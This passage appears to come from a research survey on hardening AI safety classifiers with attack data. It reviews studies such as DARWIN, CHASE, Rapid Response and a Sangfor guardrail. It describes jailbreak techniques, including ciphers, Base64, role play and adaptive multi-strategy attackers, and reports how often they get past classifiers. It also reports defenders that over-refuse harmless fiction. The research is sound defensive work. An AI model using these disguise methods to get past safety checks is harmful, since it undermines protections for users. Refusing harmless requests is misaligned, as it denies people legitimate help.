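|---|---|
| New example | A request for a different phishing email, also in Base64 |
| New variant | A request for a phishing email, encoded in Base64 twice |
| New family | A request for a phishing email disguised as a scene in a novel |
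| New harm | A Base64 request for gambling tips, which the operator has just banned |
| Adaptive attacker | Someone who tries one disguise after another until the classifier passes one |

New examples, new variants and new families of attack are progressively less like the training attacks. A new category of harm, like the gambling requests that Sangfor's guardrail missed, is a separate problem, because a classifier trained on disguises, however much data it sees, cannot learn from them what its operator has newly banned. None of the experiments below keeps a whole category of harm out of training, so they don't test this.

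An adaptive attacker tailors the test attacks to the classifier and may end up with a new variant of a known family or a new family. The relevant measure is then whether any of many attempts works, rather than how often a typical attempt does.

Whether an attack counts as a variant or a new family depends on the classification scheme, so a claim about unseen families is more convincing when the researchers fixed the scheme beforehand. One candidate is the scheme in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which sorts published attacks into families, categories and individual techniques according to the mechanism that gets them past a model's safety controls. Its rules aim to give each attack exactly one place. The benchmark's organizers don't disclose which attacks it contains, which should make it harder for developers to train on them.

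### One example and a thousand imitations

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) studied how quickly a classifier can learn to stop a jailbreak once someone has spotted it in use. Peng and colleagues placed the classifier Llama Guard 2 in front of three chat models and gave the defense one successful attack from each of six published strategies. A language model then wrote about 1,000 imitations of each attack, using the same technique to ask for other harmful things. They fine-tuned the classifier on these attacks and an equal number of ordinary chats, and set its threshold so that the system refused as many prompts as before.

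Attack success fell by 99.6% on further attacks that used the same strategies, and by 93.6% on altered versions. The 99.6% concerns new examples, since the test requests differed from those in training. For the other figure, it matters how Peng and colleagues altered the attacks:

| Strategy | In training | In the altered test |
|---|---|---|
| Cipher | Caesar cipher or ASCII codes | Morse code |
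| ReNeLLM (hides the request in a routine task) | Completing a table or a Python script | Completing a paragraph |
| Crescendo (escalates over several turns) | Plain text | Base64 or letters swapped for digits |
| Skeleton Key (asks for a warning instead of a refusal) | Instruction to add a warning | The same, plus an instruction to open with an agreement |
| PAIR (a language model revises the prompt until it works) | Ordinary PAIR prompts | The same, plus translated words, misspellings and random characters |
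| Many-shot (fills the prompt with examples of compliance) | Fewer examples | More examples |

Peng and colleagues never left a whole strategy out of training, so the 93.6% applies only to new variants of strategies the classifier had trained on. Some of these variants barely differ from the original attack, such as a many-shot prompt with more examples. The largest change is the switch from a Caesar cipher to Morse code, which a fine-grained taxonomy of attacks might count as a new family.

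The experiment gives good evidence that variety helps. When Peng and colleagues used no imitations, they repeated the single observed attack until the training set was just as large. Attacks then succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over both tests, compared with about 1.3% with the full set of imitations. The improvement therefore came from training on the technique applied to many requests, rather than from more data.

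They also tried a defense that used text patterns to filter prompts. After one example per strategy, it cut attack success on the familiar versions more than fifteenfold, but it lost much more of its effect on the altered versions than the fine-tuned classifier did. The classifier had evidently learned something broader than particular strings of characters.

Imitations can also lose the harmful intent and become mislabeled examples. One that should have asked how to build a bomb instead asked how to build an emergency warning signal from household items.

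### How DARWIN trains its classifier

Qi and colleagues' system, DARWIN, allows a harder test because they kept entire attack families out of its training. DARWIN's attacker also changes from round to round.

The attacker draws on a pool of written strategies that grows from 50 to 200. New strategies come from public sources such as online communities and safety reports, from combining or mutating existing strategies, and from revising ones that failed. A candidate joins the pool if it differs enough from the others and succeeds at least 80% of the time against a small chat model.

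To disguise a prompt, the attacker applies one strategy. If the classifier still gives the right label, the attacker adds another strategy on top, up to three in all, before starting again. A table of preferences T(i,j) determines how likely it is to follow strategy i with strategy j. After each attempt the program updates the table:

T(i,j) ← T(i,j) + α · ( r + γ · maxₖ T(j,k) − T(i,j) )

The reward r is 1 if the disguise worked and 0 if it didn't, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.5. The program then rescales the row to sum to 1. With 200 strategies, every follow-up starts with a 0.5% chance. One success raises that to about 9.5%, while one failure barely lowers it. The attacker therefore quickly returns to combinations that have worked against its current target, which steers the training data toward the classifier's failures.

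The classifier starts as Qwen3Guard, an existing guard model with 8 billion parameters, and trains for 20 rounds. In each round Qi and colleagues minimize

L(θ) = E[ ℓ(θ; x̃, y) ] + λ · E[ ℓ(θ; x, y) ]

where x is a plain prompt, x̃ its disguised version, y the correct label for both, E the average over the batch, and λ = 1. A language model first removes disguised prompts whose meaning has changed.

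Each round uses 500 examples, made from 25 harmful and 225 harmless prompts, each in a disguised and a plain version. Over 20 rounds, only 500 of the 10,000 examples are disguised harmful prompts. A small number of well-chosen attacks may be enough to change a classifier that already recognizes many harmful requests.

### What the loop adds at an equal budget

Qi and colleagues compared the full loop with four alternatives that had the same budget and number of training examples. The table gives average recall over nine public collections of harmful prompts.

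| Training | Recall |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard before this training | 84.7% |
| Fixed dataset written by the final attacker (200 strategies) | 89.6% |
| Fresh attacks on the current classifier, fixed pool of 100 strategies | 90.3% |
| Fresh attacks on the current classifier, fixed pool of 200 strategies | 92.5% |
| Growing pool, but no feedback from the current classifier to the attacker's strategies | 91.7% |
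| Full loop | 95.0% |

Two of these comparisons are directly relevant to failure curricula. The fixed dataset and the fixed pool of 200 strategies come from the same attacker and differ mainly in whether the attacker targets the current classifier. Targeting the current classifier reduced the share of missed prompts from 10.4% to 7.5%. Letting the classifier's responses shape a growing pool reduced it from 8.3% to 5.0%. The studies with human attackers had no comparison that addressed the question as directly.

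Qi and colleagues report only recall for these alternatives, which weakens the result because recall can rise while a classifier wrongly flags more harmless prompts. In another of their experiments, leaving the disguised versions of harmless prompts out of training raised recall, but the share of everyday questions from the test set PIQA that the classifier passed fell from 98.8% to 81.5%, and the share of harmless prompts about sensitive topics that it passed fell from 80.0% to 59.0%. With no harmless training prompts at all, the shares were 58.2% and 25.0%. The alternatives in the table were presumably all trained on harmless prompts, so differences this large seem unlikely, but a modest difference in how readily they flag prompts could still explain some of the gap. Each classifier also seems to come from a single training run.

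The gains varied widely across the nine collections. On HarmBench, Qwen3Guard already caught 98.2% of the prompts, which left little room for improvement. On S-Eval, recall rose from 52.0% to 90.0%, which accounts for about two fifths of the average gain over Qwen3Guard. On JailbreakHub, a set of jailbreaks that people had shared online, recall rose from 80.4% to 95.2%. None of these collections was a controlled test of new families, since similar attacks could have appeared in training.

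### When the whole family is new

For that test, Qi and colleagues set aside several attack families, defined by mechanism, before training began. They combined 30 strategies from these families with 100 harmful requests that were also absent from training. They then removed anything too similar to the training material, first with a program and then by hand.

The classifier from the stage with 50 strategies in the pool let 54% of these attacks through. By the stage with 200 strategies, it let 26% through, compared with 38% for the version without feedback from the current classifier and 49% for a version whose attacker kept its original 50 strategies. This is good evidence for the third premise because the improvement is large, it concerns new families, and the versions with less adaptation improved less. It is also the result most vulnerable to a hidden shift in the threshold, because Qi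 and colleagues don't report how many harmless prompts each version blocked at each stage.

The remaining 26% is still high, since about one prompt in four got through on its first try even though nobody had adjusted it to the classifier. If attempts were independent, an attacker with five of them would get at least one prompt through 78% of the time. They probably aren't independent, and the same average could come from every strategy working a quarter of the time or, at the other extreme, from only about eight of the 30 working, but working every time. In that case, an attacker who finds one of the eight has a reusable way past the classifier. The 26% overstates the danger in one respect, because some of the prompts that got through might confuse the chat model or make it refuse.

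Qi and colleagues also tested the classifier against attackers that adapt. They saved the attacker and the classifier at seven stages and ran every attacker against every classifier, with up to 60 attempts per request. The attacker with 150 strategies got 84% of requests past the classifier from the 50-strategy stage. Later classifiers did better against earlier attackers, which suggests that earlier fixes lasted. But all these attackers come from the same line of development that produced the training data, so the test measures progress only against familiar kinds of attack.

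An attacker that a model wasn't trained against can succeed far more often. Two other research teams had hardened chat models in their own loops of attack and defense, and DARWIN's attacker succeeded on 92% to 100% of requests to four of these models, after 3 to 21 attempts on average. Qi and colleagues don't report the reverse experiment, which would test their classifier against another team's adaptive attacker. Until someone runs it, the fall from 54% to 26% is evidence of protection against prepared attacks from new families, but not against adaptive attackers.

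*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes AdvGuard, a detector for attempts to make a chatbot reveal its hidden instructions. The detector was trained on three of four attack families and tested on the fourth, with each family left out in turn. Average recall was 99.98%, with no false alarms. Every attack has the same goal, so the detector can learn to recognize that goal whatever the technique. A general safety classifier has to recognize hundreds of goals, so near-perfect transfer is probably more realistic for a classifier with one narrow job.

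### New attacks as combinations of old ones

Researchers have different explanations for why training on some attacks helps against others, and the explanations lead to different advice about training data.

In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) argue that new jailbreaks are mostly combinations of old techniques. They used language models to extract the "adversarial skills" in each attack from 32 papers spanning two years. They compressed these into a small dictionary of basic skills and found that they could describe later attacks as combinations of a few skills from earlier attacks. The more skills the dictionary covered, the better it explained new attacks. Training models on many different combinations of skills made them substantially more robust to unseen attacks, including multi-turn attacks, while over-refusal stayed low.

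If Dabas and colleagues are right that the number of different skills in the training data matters more than the number of examples, simple failure curricula are at a disadvantage because they can add many examples but few new skills. In the three-family example, a rule that follows the errors takes most of its training examples from role play, even if those attacks all use the same skill. Selecting for coverage would replace some of them with attacks that use skills rare in the training data. A developer could combine the two approaches by looking for skills, or pairs of skills, on which the classifier fails.

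DARWIN's attacker fits this account. With 200 strategies and up to three in a row, it can build about eight million sequences. It succeeded on 78.2% of HarmBench requests to the chat model Claude Sonnet 4.6, while an attacker that picked at random from 200 collected strategies succeeded on 25.2%. Both had the same number of strategies, so how an attacker selects, combines and refines them matters. When Qi and colleagues removed the attacker's access to outside sources, its success rate fell to 52.0%, a bigger drop than from removing any other component they tested. Recombining known strategies appears to be effective, but less so than when the attacker can also use newly published ideas.

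The dictionary calls for caution because a large enough set of basic skills can describe almost any attack after the fact. Describing an attack as "role play plus encoding" doesn't guarantee that a classifier trained on both would have stopped it. Academic attack papers also build on one another, so they may overstate how much attackers in general reuse earlier techniques. The training results are better evidence than the descriptions because they come from tests on attacks left out of training.

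### A free attacker and a fixed one

*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison between broad and narrow attack data. It hardens a chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rather than a classifier, so its refusal rates don't carry over to classifiers, but the question of which attacks to train on is the same for both.

Markasserithodi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model as the attacker. It receives only an instruction to rewrite a harmful request while keeping its intent, with no jailbreak templates. The reward multiplies a score for getting past the defender by a score for preserving the intent, so a prompt that gets through but is no longer harmful receives no reward. The attacker learned to use fictional stories, invented personas, hypothetical scenarios and academic framing. The researchers trained one defender on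 these rewrites and another, in exactly the same way, on attacks from PAIR.

They scored the harm in each answer from 0 (refused or useless) to 1 (specific and convincing). The table shows averages over two sets of harmful requests.

| Test attack | Undefended model | Trained on PAIR attacks | Trained on the free attacker's rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| TAP (branching search) | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
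| AutoDAN (genetic search) | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| PAP (persuasion techniques) | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Translation into rare languages | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

Training on the free attacker's rewrites reduced average harm by 43.2%, and training on PAIR attacks reduced it by 28.6%. These averages understate the difference because they include PAIR attacks, which the PAIR-trained defender had already seen and resisted very well. On the other four attacks, which were new to both defenders, training on the free attacker's rewrites reduced harm by about 51% and training on PAIR by about 9%.

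Whether the test families count as new depends on how attacks are classified. PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN are methods of searching for a prompt, and different methods can produce similar prompts. Markasserithodi and colleagues themselves suggest that their attacker found framings that recur across the other methods. TAP and AutoDAN are new families if attacks are sorted by search method, but if they are sorted by the finished text, many of their prompts might be variants of what the defender had trained on.

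The method failed on translated prompts, which differ most clearly from the training attacks. On requests from the benchmark JailbreakBench, translated into languages such as Zulu and Guarani, the harm score rose from 0.040 to 0.115 after training on the free attacker's rewrites, and to 0.124 after training on PAIR attacks, though these scores are still low. Two more rounds of attack and defense increased the overall reduction in harm from 43.2% to 76.0%, but the score on the translated prompts was still 0.104. The attacker could choose any disguise, but it apparently never moved far enough from English to supply the missing examples.

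The defender also came to refuse most harmless requests involving fiction. It helped with only 44% of 250 harmless prompts designed to sound alarming, and with 8% of those set in a game or story. This supports the explanation that protection transfers because the defender learned to refuse a style of request that many attacks share. Refusing that style stops attacks, including new ones, but it also denies help to harmless users who write stories. The protection is also incomplete, since hand-written role-play jailbreaks from JailbreakBench still succeeded 27.8% of the time.

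### Training on no attacks at all

Another possible explanation is that protection comes mainly from the model's existing representation of harmful intent rather than from attack data. If that representation is good, a few plain examples might be enough to train the model to use it. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this.

Obidov and colleagues' defense selects 20% of a chat model's attention heads (components that move information between words) and learns to turn each one's output up or down depending on the prompt, without changing the model's own parameters. The main version trains on 30 examples, 15 harmful and 15 harmless. They varied the harmful examples used in training and tested the defense on nine types of attack. These were undisguised requests, hand-written jailbreaks, PAIR, and six methods that use the model's internal calculations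 to find strings of text that provoke an answer. GCG is the best known of those six. The table shows averages across five chat models.

| Harmful training examples | Attacks rejected, all types | PAIR attacks rejected | Harmless prompts wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (undefended) | 71.2% | 48.9% | 8.6% |
| 15 plain requests | 96.4% | 93.8% | 10.3% |
| 5 plain, 5 hand-written, 5 GCG | 96.6% | 92.3% | 10.1% |
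| 15 GCG | 97.2% | 92.3% | 11.4% |
| 15 hand-written | 98.3% | 98.5% | 11.1% |

Fifteen plain requests did almost as well as a mixture of three attack types (96.4% against 96.6%). This is a serious problem for any claim that protection against unseen families requires attack data. Much of the apparent transfer between attacks might come from examples of any kind making the model refuse harmful requests more firmly. A study can't rule this out without a version trained only on plain requests, which Qi and colleagues' comparison lacks.

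Some kinds of attack examples did help. Training on hand-written jailbreaks cut the share of attacks that got through from 3.6% to 1.7%, but slightly increased wrong refusals. It also cut the share of PAIR attacks that got through from 6.2% to 1.5%, a benefit that training on GCG attacks did not give. Hand-written jailbreaks and PAIR both wrap the request in a persuasive story, so this again looks like transfer between attacks whose finished prompts are similar.

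The choice of test attacks also favors plain training. GCG and related attacks typically add text to a request but leave the request readable. Together with undisguised requests, they make up seven of the nine test types. A model that refuses the plain request firmly enough will probably also refuse it with the added text. The test includes no ciphers or rare languages, which would hide the harmful content.

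Several differences between this defense and a separate classifier also matter:

- A chat model has to understand a request in order to answer it, so a disguise that works has usually left the harmful meaning somewhere inside the model. A smaller classifier in front of it might not be able to read the same cipher at all.
- Obidov and colleagues trained each model on refusals of the kind it already produced. The 15 examples strengthened an existing habit and didn't have to teach a new one.
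- In the human check of their scoring, a response to a harmful prompt counted as correct if it refused or simply gave no real help. A classifier gets no credit when the chat model behind it is confused.

A classifier can recognize almost all plainly harmful requests and still fail to stop an attacker who disguises them. Qwen3Guard flagged 98.2% of HarmBench's prompts, but DARWIN's attacker got 99.7% of HarmBench requests past it, in fewer than three attempts on average.

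Obidov and colleagues' defense also stopped fewer adaptive attacks than prepared ones. After the same training on plain requests, the model let through 6.2% of prepared PAIR prompts, compared with 18.5% when PAIR could revise its prompts against the defended model. For GCG, the share rose from 4.4% to 11.1%. Plain examples may therefore be enough to make a capable model resist most prepared attacks, but the case for attack curricula is stronger when disguises hide a request's meaning or attackers adapt.

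### Learning the attacker's style

A classifier can also do well on unseen attacks in testing without doing as well after deployment. If one language model writes all the training attacks, the classifier may learn that model's phrasing, such as common openings or ways of setting up a story. It will then stop attacks from new families when the same model wrote them, but miss attacks from families it was trained on when people wrote them.

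Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that training image classifiers for too long on adversarial examples worsens their results on new attacked images, whereas longer ordinary training usually does no harm to results on new images. They called this robust overfitting. On the CIFAR-10 dataset, the error rate on attacked test images fell to 43.2% partway through training, then rose to 51.4% by the end, although errors on the training images kept falling. On the larger ImageNet dataset, it rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. The best remedy they found was to stop training early, which by itself matched the gains that most newer methods had claimed.

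The parallel with jailbreaks is only partial. Rice and colleagues used the same kind of attack in training and testing, so their classifiers overfitted to the particular training images rather than to the attack's style. But in both settings, error on the training attacks can fall while error on new ones rises, which is another reason to measure progress on attacks kept out of training.

The classifier in *Rapid Response* could have separated much of its training data by recognizing machine-written text, because a language model wrote nearly all the harmful prompts, while the harmless ones came from a collection of real users' chats. Peng and colleagues measured wrong refusals on the same collection, so their test wouldn't reveal this shortcut. They acknowledge that fine-tuning on these chats probably helped keep refusals low. The classifier kept improving with more imitations, which suggests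 that it learned more than to recognize machine-written text, but the experiment doesn't show how much more.

In DARWIN, the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model disguises both harmful and harmless prompts, so the classifier can learn little about the correct label from its phrasing. The classifier may still miss harmful intent in prompts worded by another model or a person. If Mistral also wrote the prompts from the held-out families, as it did in DARWIN's other attacks, then the 26% comes from techniques that were new to the classifier but worded in a style it had seen in training.

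A stricter test would hold out both the attack family and the model that generated the training attacks. The developer would test the classifier on attacks written by a different language model and by people, then compare recall with that on the original generator's attacks at the same false positive rate. If recall on the same family drops sharply when only the writer changes, the classifier has learned the generator's style. More training rounds against that generator would then probably improve the training figures without adding much protection.

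## Blocking harmless requests, and how much of the training set should be failures

The case for failure curricula is based partly on the premise that a classifier learns most from the examples it gets wrong. The main objection is that a training set made of failures misrepresents real traffic. Most people who ask a chat model to play a character want a story or a game, but if a developer collects only successful role-play attacks, every role-play request in the training set will be harmful.

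### How failures distort the base rate

Suppose the developer in the three-family example adds 1,000 harmful role-play prompts to a training set that contains no other role play. The classifier can fit all 1,000 by learning to label all role play as harmful. Once deployed, it receives 10,000 role-play chats, 100 of them harmful. If it follows that rule, it catches all 100 and wrongly blocks the other 9,900. The number of wrong blocks will usually be lower, because the classifier has also seen other harmless prompts in training and may recognize similar content inside a role play.

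Adding harmless role play helps, but the classifier's scores still reflect the proportions in its training data. Let π_train be the harmful share of role play in training and π_real the harmful share in service. If harmful prompts look the same in both places, and harmless ones do too, then

real odds of harm = odds implied by the score × [π_real / (1 − π_real)] ÷ [π_train / (1 − π_train)]

With 1% of real role-play chats harmful, a score of 0.9 has these meanings:

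| Harmful share of role play in training | Real chance that a chat scoring 0.9 is harmful |
|---|---|
| 1% | 90% |
| 10% | 45% |
| 50% | 8.3% |
| 90% | 1.0% |

When only the proportions differ, the developer can correct the scores with this formula or raise the threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) points to established methods for detecting and correcting such a shift. In one test in *Available Guardrails* (2026), reweighting for a changed mix of requests raised precision from 75.3% to 93.5%, but the system then acted on only 45.5% of its inputs.

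The formula has no solution when π_train is 100%. The classifier has then seen nothing that distinguishes harmless role play from harmful role play, so it may give both nearly the same score, in which case no threshold can separate them.

Collecting false alarms along with missed attacks doesn't restore the real proportion of harmful chats either. If the classifier misses 60 of the 100 attacks and wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 harmless chats, its failures are 60 attacks and 198 harmless chats, so 23% of them are harmful instead of 1%. The labels in such a set also contradict all of the classifier's decisions, because every chat that scored above the threshold is harmless and every chat that scored below it is harmful.

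### The same shortcut in real classifiers

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe the general mechanism in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*. If a surface feature, such as a word, predicts the training label much better than the prompt's intent does, a classifier can reach a low loss by relying on the feature alone. They tested five prompt injection classifiers on 113 harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks. ProtectAIv2 flagged 53.9% of the prompts, but 23.8% after the researchers removed the words. For PromptGuard2, the rate fell from 11.5% to 1.7%. Deepset flagged about 87% with or without the words, so they can't explain most of its false alarms.

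Adding even a small amount of attack data can make a classifier block more harmless requests. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, added 435 attacks in underrepresented formats, such as spreadsheets and log files, to a training set of roughly 76,000 examples. Recall rose from 70.2% to 76.0%, and the classifier allowed slightly more ordinary harmless prompts. But the false positive rate on 339 harmless prompts with trigger words rose from 24.8% to 35.7%, which a developer who tested only on ordinary harmless text would have missed.

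Some newer classifiers handle these words much better. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that on the same test prompts, Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged none of those with one trigger word and 3.5% of those with three, while the classifier Granite reached 10.6%. Disguises that take up a whole prompt still cause errors. In *Reflect-Guard* (2026), a classifier that reasons about a prompt's intent reduced missed attacks from its baseline's 291 to 103, but increased false alarms from 34 to 142. All the additional false alarms were harmless prompts that looked like attacks, including a story about a hacking competition.

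### How the Sangfor guardrail updates itself

Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails (SESG), Ming and colleagues' system at Sangfor, is the fullest test of a failure curriculum in a deployed safety classifier. They trained the first version of the 1.7-billion-parameter classifier, v0, on about 200,000 records in Chinese and English. Between April and June 2026, they took it through the six rounds they report in detail.

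A round starts when Sangfor's security staff confirm a new threat. They learn of new jailbreak techniques from customers, internal attacks, research papers and security forums. They learn of new kinds of harm mostly from customers, such as a bank that noticed requests for gambling help getting through. SESG also searches for new harms automatically, by measuring how far each conversation lies from its ten nearest training examples and grouping the most unusual ones. Once a group has at least 30 members, the staff decide whether it represents a new harm. They write a description of each confirmed threat and supply at least 30 examples.

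Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new technique, such as rewriting requests in classical Chinese, they apply the same disguise to both halves. For a new harm, every harmless example is on the same topic as the harmful ones. The gambling data, for instance, pairs requests for betting strategies with questions about detecting illegal money flows. The harmless half therefore addresses the base-rate problem in the role-play example. Another model checks the labels against rules written for that threat, since a mislabeled example would look like a failure.

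Next, SESG runs the current classifier on each example eight times with some randomness in its output. It counts an example as hard if

e(x) ≥ 1 or p̄(x) ≤ 0.8

where e(x) is the number of wrong verdicts and p̄(x) is the classifier's average confidence in its verdicts. This definition is broader than outright failure. An example that the classifier gets right 90% of the time still has a 57% chance of at least one error in eight passes.

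SESG keeps all the hard examples and some of the easy ones. It keeps up to one easy example for every four hard ones on the label the classifier handles worse, and up to one for every two on the label it handles better. It then trains a fresh model on everything kept from all rounds.

SESG deploys the new version if its F1 (out of 100) is at least 95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If its F1 on the new threat is below 90, SESG generates the data again. In between, it adds a reinforcement learning stage that penalizes missed attacks more than false alarms. Two of the six rounds needed this stage. In the role-play round, the stage raised F1 on role play from 93.5 to 98.4, but F1 on mathematical disguises, a threat the classifier hadn't yet trained on, fell from 73.2 to 68.7.

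### Why hard examples alone did worse

Ming and colleagues tested the selection rule on two threats where v0 made opposite mistakes. It missed most requests for gambling help and blocked most harmless role play.

| Examples used from the new batch | Gambling: recall | Gambling: false positive rate | Gambling: F1 | Role play: recall | Role play: false positive rate | Role play: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
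| None (v0) | 42.6% | 17.8% | 52.4 | 97.4% | 66.9% | 84.1 |
| Full batch | 96.9% | 2.0% | 97.3 | 97.6% | 1.4% | 98.5 |
| Hard examples only | 89.9% | 8.8% | 90.1 | 89.4% | 3.1% | 89.4 |
| Hard examples, easy ones at reversed rates | 96.6% | 8.0% | 94.0 | 95.3% | 1.4% | 97.3 |
| Hard examples, easy ones at the chosen rates | 98.9% | 1.5% | 98.6 | 97.7% | 1.7% | 98.4 |

The role-play F1 of 89.4 for training on hard examples only is probably a mistake. The test set has 1,260 harmful and 643 harmless role-play prompts, so the recall and false positive rate imply an F1 of about 93.6. Training on hard examples only still does worst, but it may trail by 5 points on role play rather than 9.

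Ming and colleagues attribute the failure to the direction of the classifier's errors. On gambling, v0 mostly misses attacks, so the hard examples are mostly harmful, and a classifier trained on them leans toward blocking. On role play, it leans toward allowing requests. The false positive rate on gambling and the recall on role play fit this explanation.

However, label balance can't be the whole explanation. If Ming and colleagues applied their formula as written, the totals they report imply that 73% of the hard gambling examples were harmful. Adding easy examples at the chosen rates lowers this share only to 69%, yet F1 rises from 90.1 to 98.6. Reversing the rates raises the share to 77%, which is even less balanced, but still gives better results than hard-only training. Hard-only training also lowers recall on gambling, even though most of its examples are harmful.

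A likelier reason is that each round trains a fresh model, which hasn't yet learned the examples that were easy for the previous version. Without them, it has to learn a new threat from borderline cases only. The role-play results fit this explanation well. Recall is 89.4% with no easy harmful examples, 95.3% with about 140 and 97.7% with about 285, which already matches the full batch. Kaushik and colleagues saw the same pattern in their randomized trial, where models trained only on successful attacks did worse on outside tests than models trained on a mixture.

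Training with the chosen rule works about as well as training on the full batch, with 10 errors instead of 19 on the 756 gambling prompts and 40 instead of 39 on the 1,903 role-play prompts. Its main benefit is that it uses only 2,740 and 2,235 examples from the two batches of 4,000. But SESG still has to generate and check all 4,000 each time. If each retraining also includes the original 200,000 records, as the stable results on general tests suggest, the selection shortens training by less than 1% per round. The experiment also didn't test 2,740 examples drawn at random, so it doesn't show that choosing by difficulty works better than just using less data.

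### Six rounds in service

The table shows each version's F1 on all six new threats. Each round added the next threat in the list, so v1 is the first version trained on classical Chinese and v6 is the first trained on mathematical disguises.

| Test | v0 | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.1 | 95.6 | 95.2 | 96.4 | 96.2 |
| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 98.9 | 99.4 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
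| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 71.3 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Gambling | 52.4 | 58.1 | 55.5 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 99.0 | 98.2 |
| Role play | 84.1 | 86.8 | 84.8 | 87.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Mathematical disguises | 58.0 | 57.4 | 62.9 | 64.7 | 66.6 | 68.7 | 97.0 |
| Average of six general benchmarks | 85.3 | 85.8 | 85.2 | 86.2 | 86.4 | 86.5 | 86.8 |

The classifier's score on each threat never fell by more than 1.5 points after the round that added it. Its average across general benchmarks rose slightly, although its score on one of them, OpenAI's moderation test, fell by 4 points in the gambling round before mostly recovering. Its score on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous, rose from 79.7 to 82.7. This is good evidence that the updates didn't damage the classifier's general performance. Three other base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters showed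 the same pattern. Gains on threats that the classifier hadn't yet trained on were small by comparison, so most of the improvement came from training on each threat directly.

The tests of new threats use traffic that Sangfor collected, so Ming and colleagues also recreated three published attacks that use similar disguises. F1 on these sets rose to between 92 and 97, but the sets contain no harmless prompts, so a classifier that blocked everything would score 100. Converting F1 to recall gives an improvement from 60% to 89% for classical Chinese, 70% to 94% for role play and 56% to 86% for mathematical disguises.

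The false positive rates are harder to interpret. At v0's rate, the classifier would wrongly block about 6,600 of the 10,000 role-play chats in the earlier example. Retraining would reduce that to about 170, which is still more than the number of attacks caught. But the harmless test prompts include chats that the classifier had wrongly flagged and difficult cases that the staff wrote, so the rate on ordinary role play is probably lower. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes the same point about deception detectors and recommends estimating precision from harmless traffic like the actual service's.

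A typical round takes 16 hours: two to confirm the threat, five to generate data, three to check and select it, and six to train. Reinforcement learning adds about eight hours. Sangfor's manual process took 40 to 90 hours per threat. Over two months, SESG handled 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, which went to the staff after two failed attempts. Ming and colleagues attribute the failure to the weakness of the data-writing models in such languages. The automated attacker in *CHASE* had a similar gap with translated prompts. SESG also handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it doesn't cover attacks spread over a long conversation.

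Two of the eight authors work for Sangfor, which sells the guardrail, and the lead author did the work as an intern there. The authors chose the six threats from the 15 as representative examples. They released the test sets, so others can check the scores, but the deployment record is the company's own account.

### Adding harmless prompts in the same disguise

Researchers have tested this remedy on its own more often than any other. When Qi and colleagues removed the disguised harmless prompts from DARWIN's training, the classifier blocked far more harmless text. Ming and colleagues' paired data follows the same idea, but they didn't test their system without it.

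Li and Liu found a low-compute way to choose the harmless examples. They gave their classifier every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and noted which it flagged as attacks. A single token has no harmful intent, so each flag revealed a shortcut the classifier had learned. They then had a language model write harmless sentences with those tokens, and retrained the classifier from scratch.

| Harmless examples added | Harmless prompts with trigger words passed | Ordinary harmless prompts passed | Attacks caught |
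|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| 500 | 74.6% | 82.2% | 80.6% |
| 1,000 | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |
| 2,000 | 92.6% | 86.0% | 71.1% |

This is also a failure curriculum, aimed at false alarms. With up to 1,000 examples, the classifier improves on both harmless prompts and attacks, which changing the threshold alone can't achieve. With 2,000, it starts to miss more attacks. The test somewhat overstates the method's benefit because Li and Liu generated its prompts in much the same way as the training sentences. On difficult harmless prompts from another source, accuracy rose only from 87.9% to 91.2%.

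Experiments on chat models suggest that, for preventing refusals of harmless requests, how closely the harmless training examples resemble the harmful ones matters more than how many there are. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trained a chat model to refuse harmful requests and added either about 22,000 general instructions or 248 harmless rewrites of the harmful requests. With the general instructions, the model refused an average of 90% of prompts across five harmless test sets, including 96% of school mathematics problems. With the rewrites, it refused 29% on average and 1% of the mathematics problems. Attacks succeeded 83% of the time on average before training, 4% after training with the rewrites, and less than 1% after training with the general instructions.

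Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, tested matched harmless prompts together with the choice of failures. They had a chat model answer each attack 64 times and ranked the attacks by how many answers were harmful. They then trained it on either the hardest half or a random half, with or without an equal number of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. For the model Llama-3-8B, the results were:

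| Training | Attack success rate | Harmless look-alikes refused | Plain harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Hardest half and look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random half and look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

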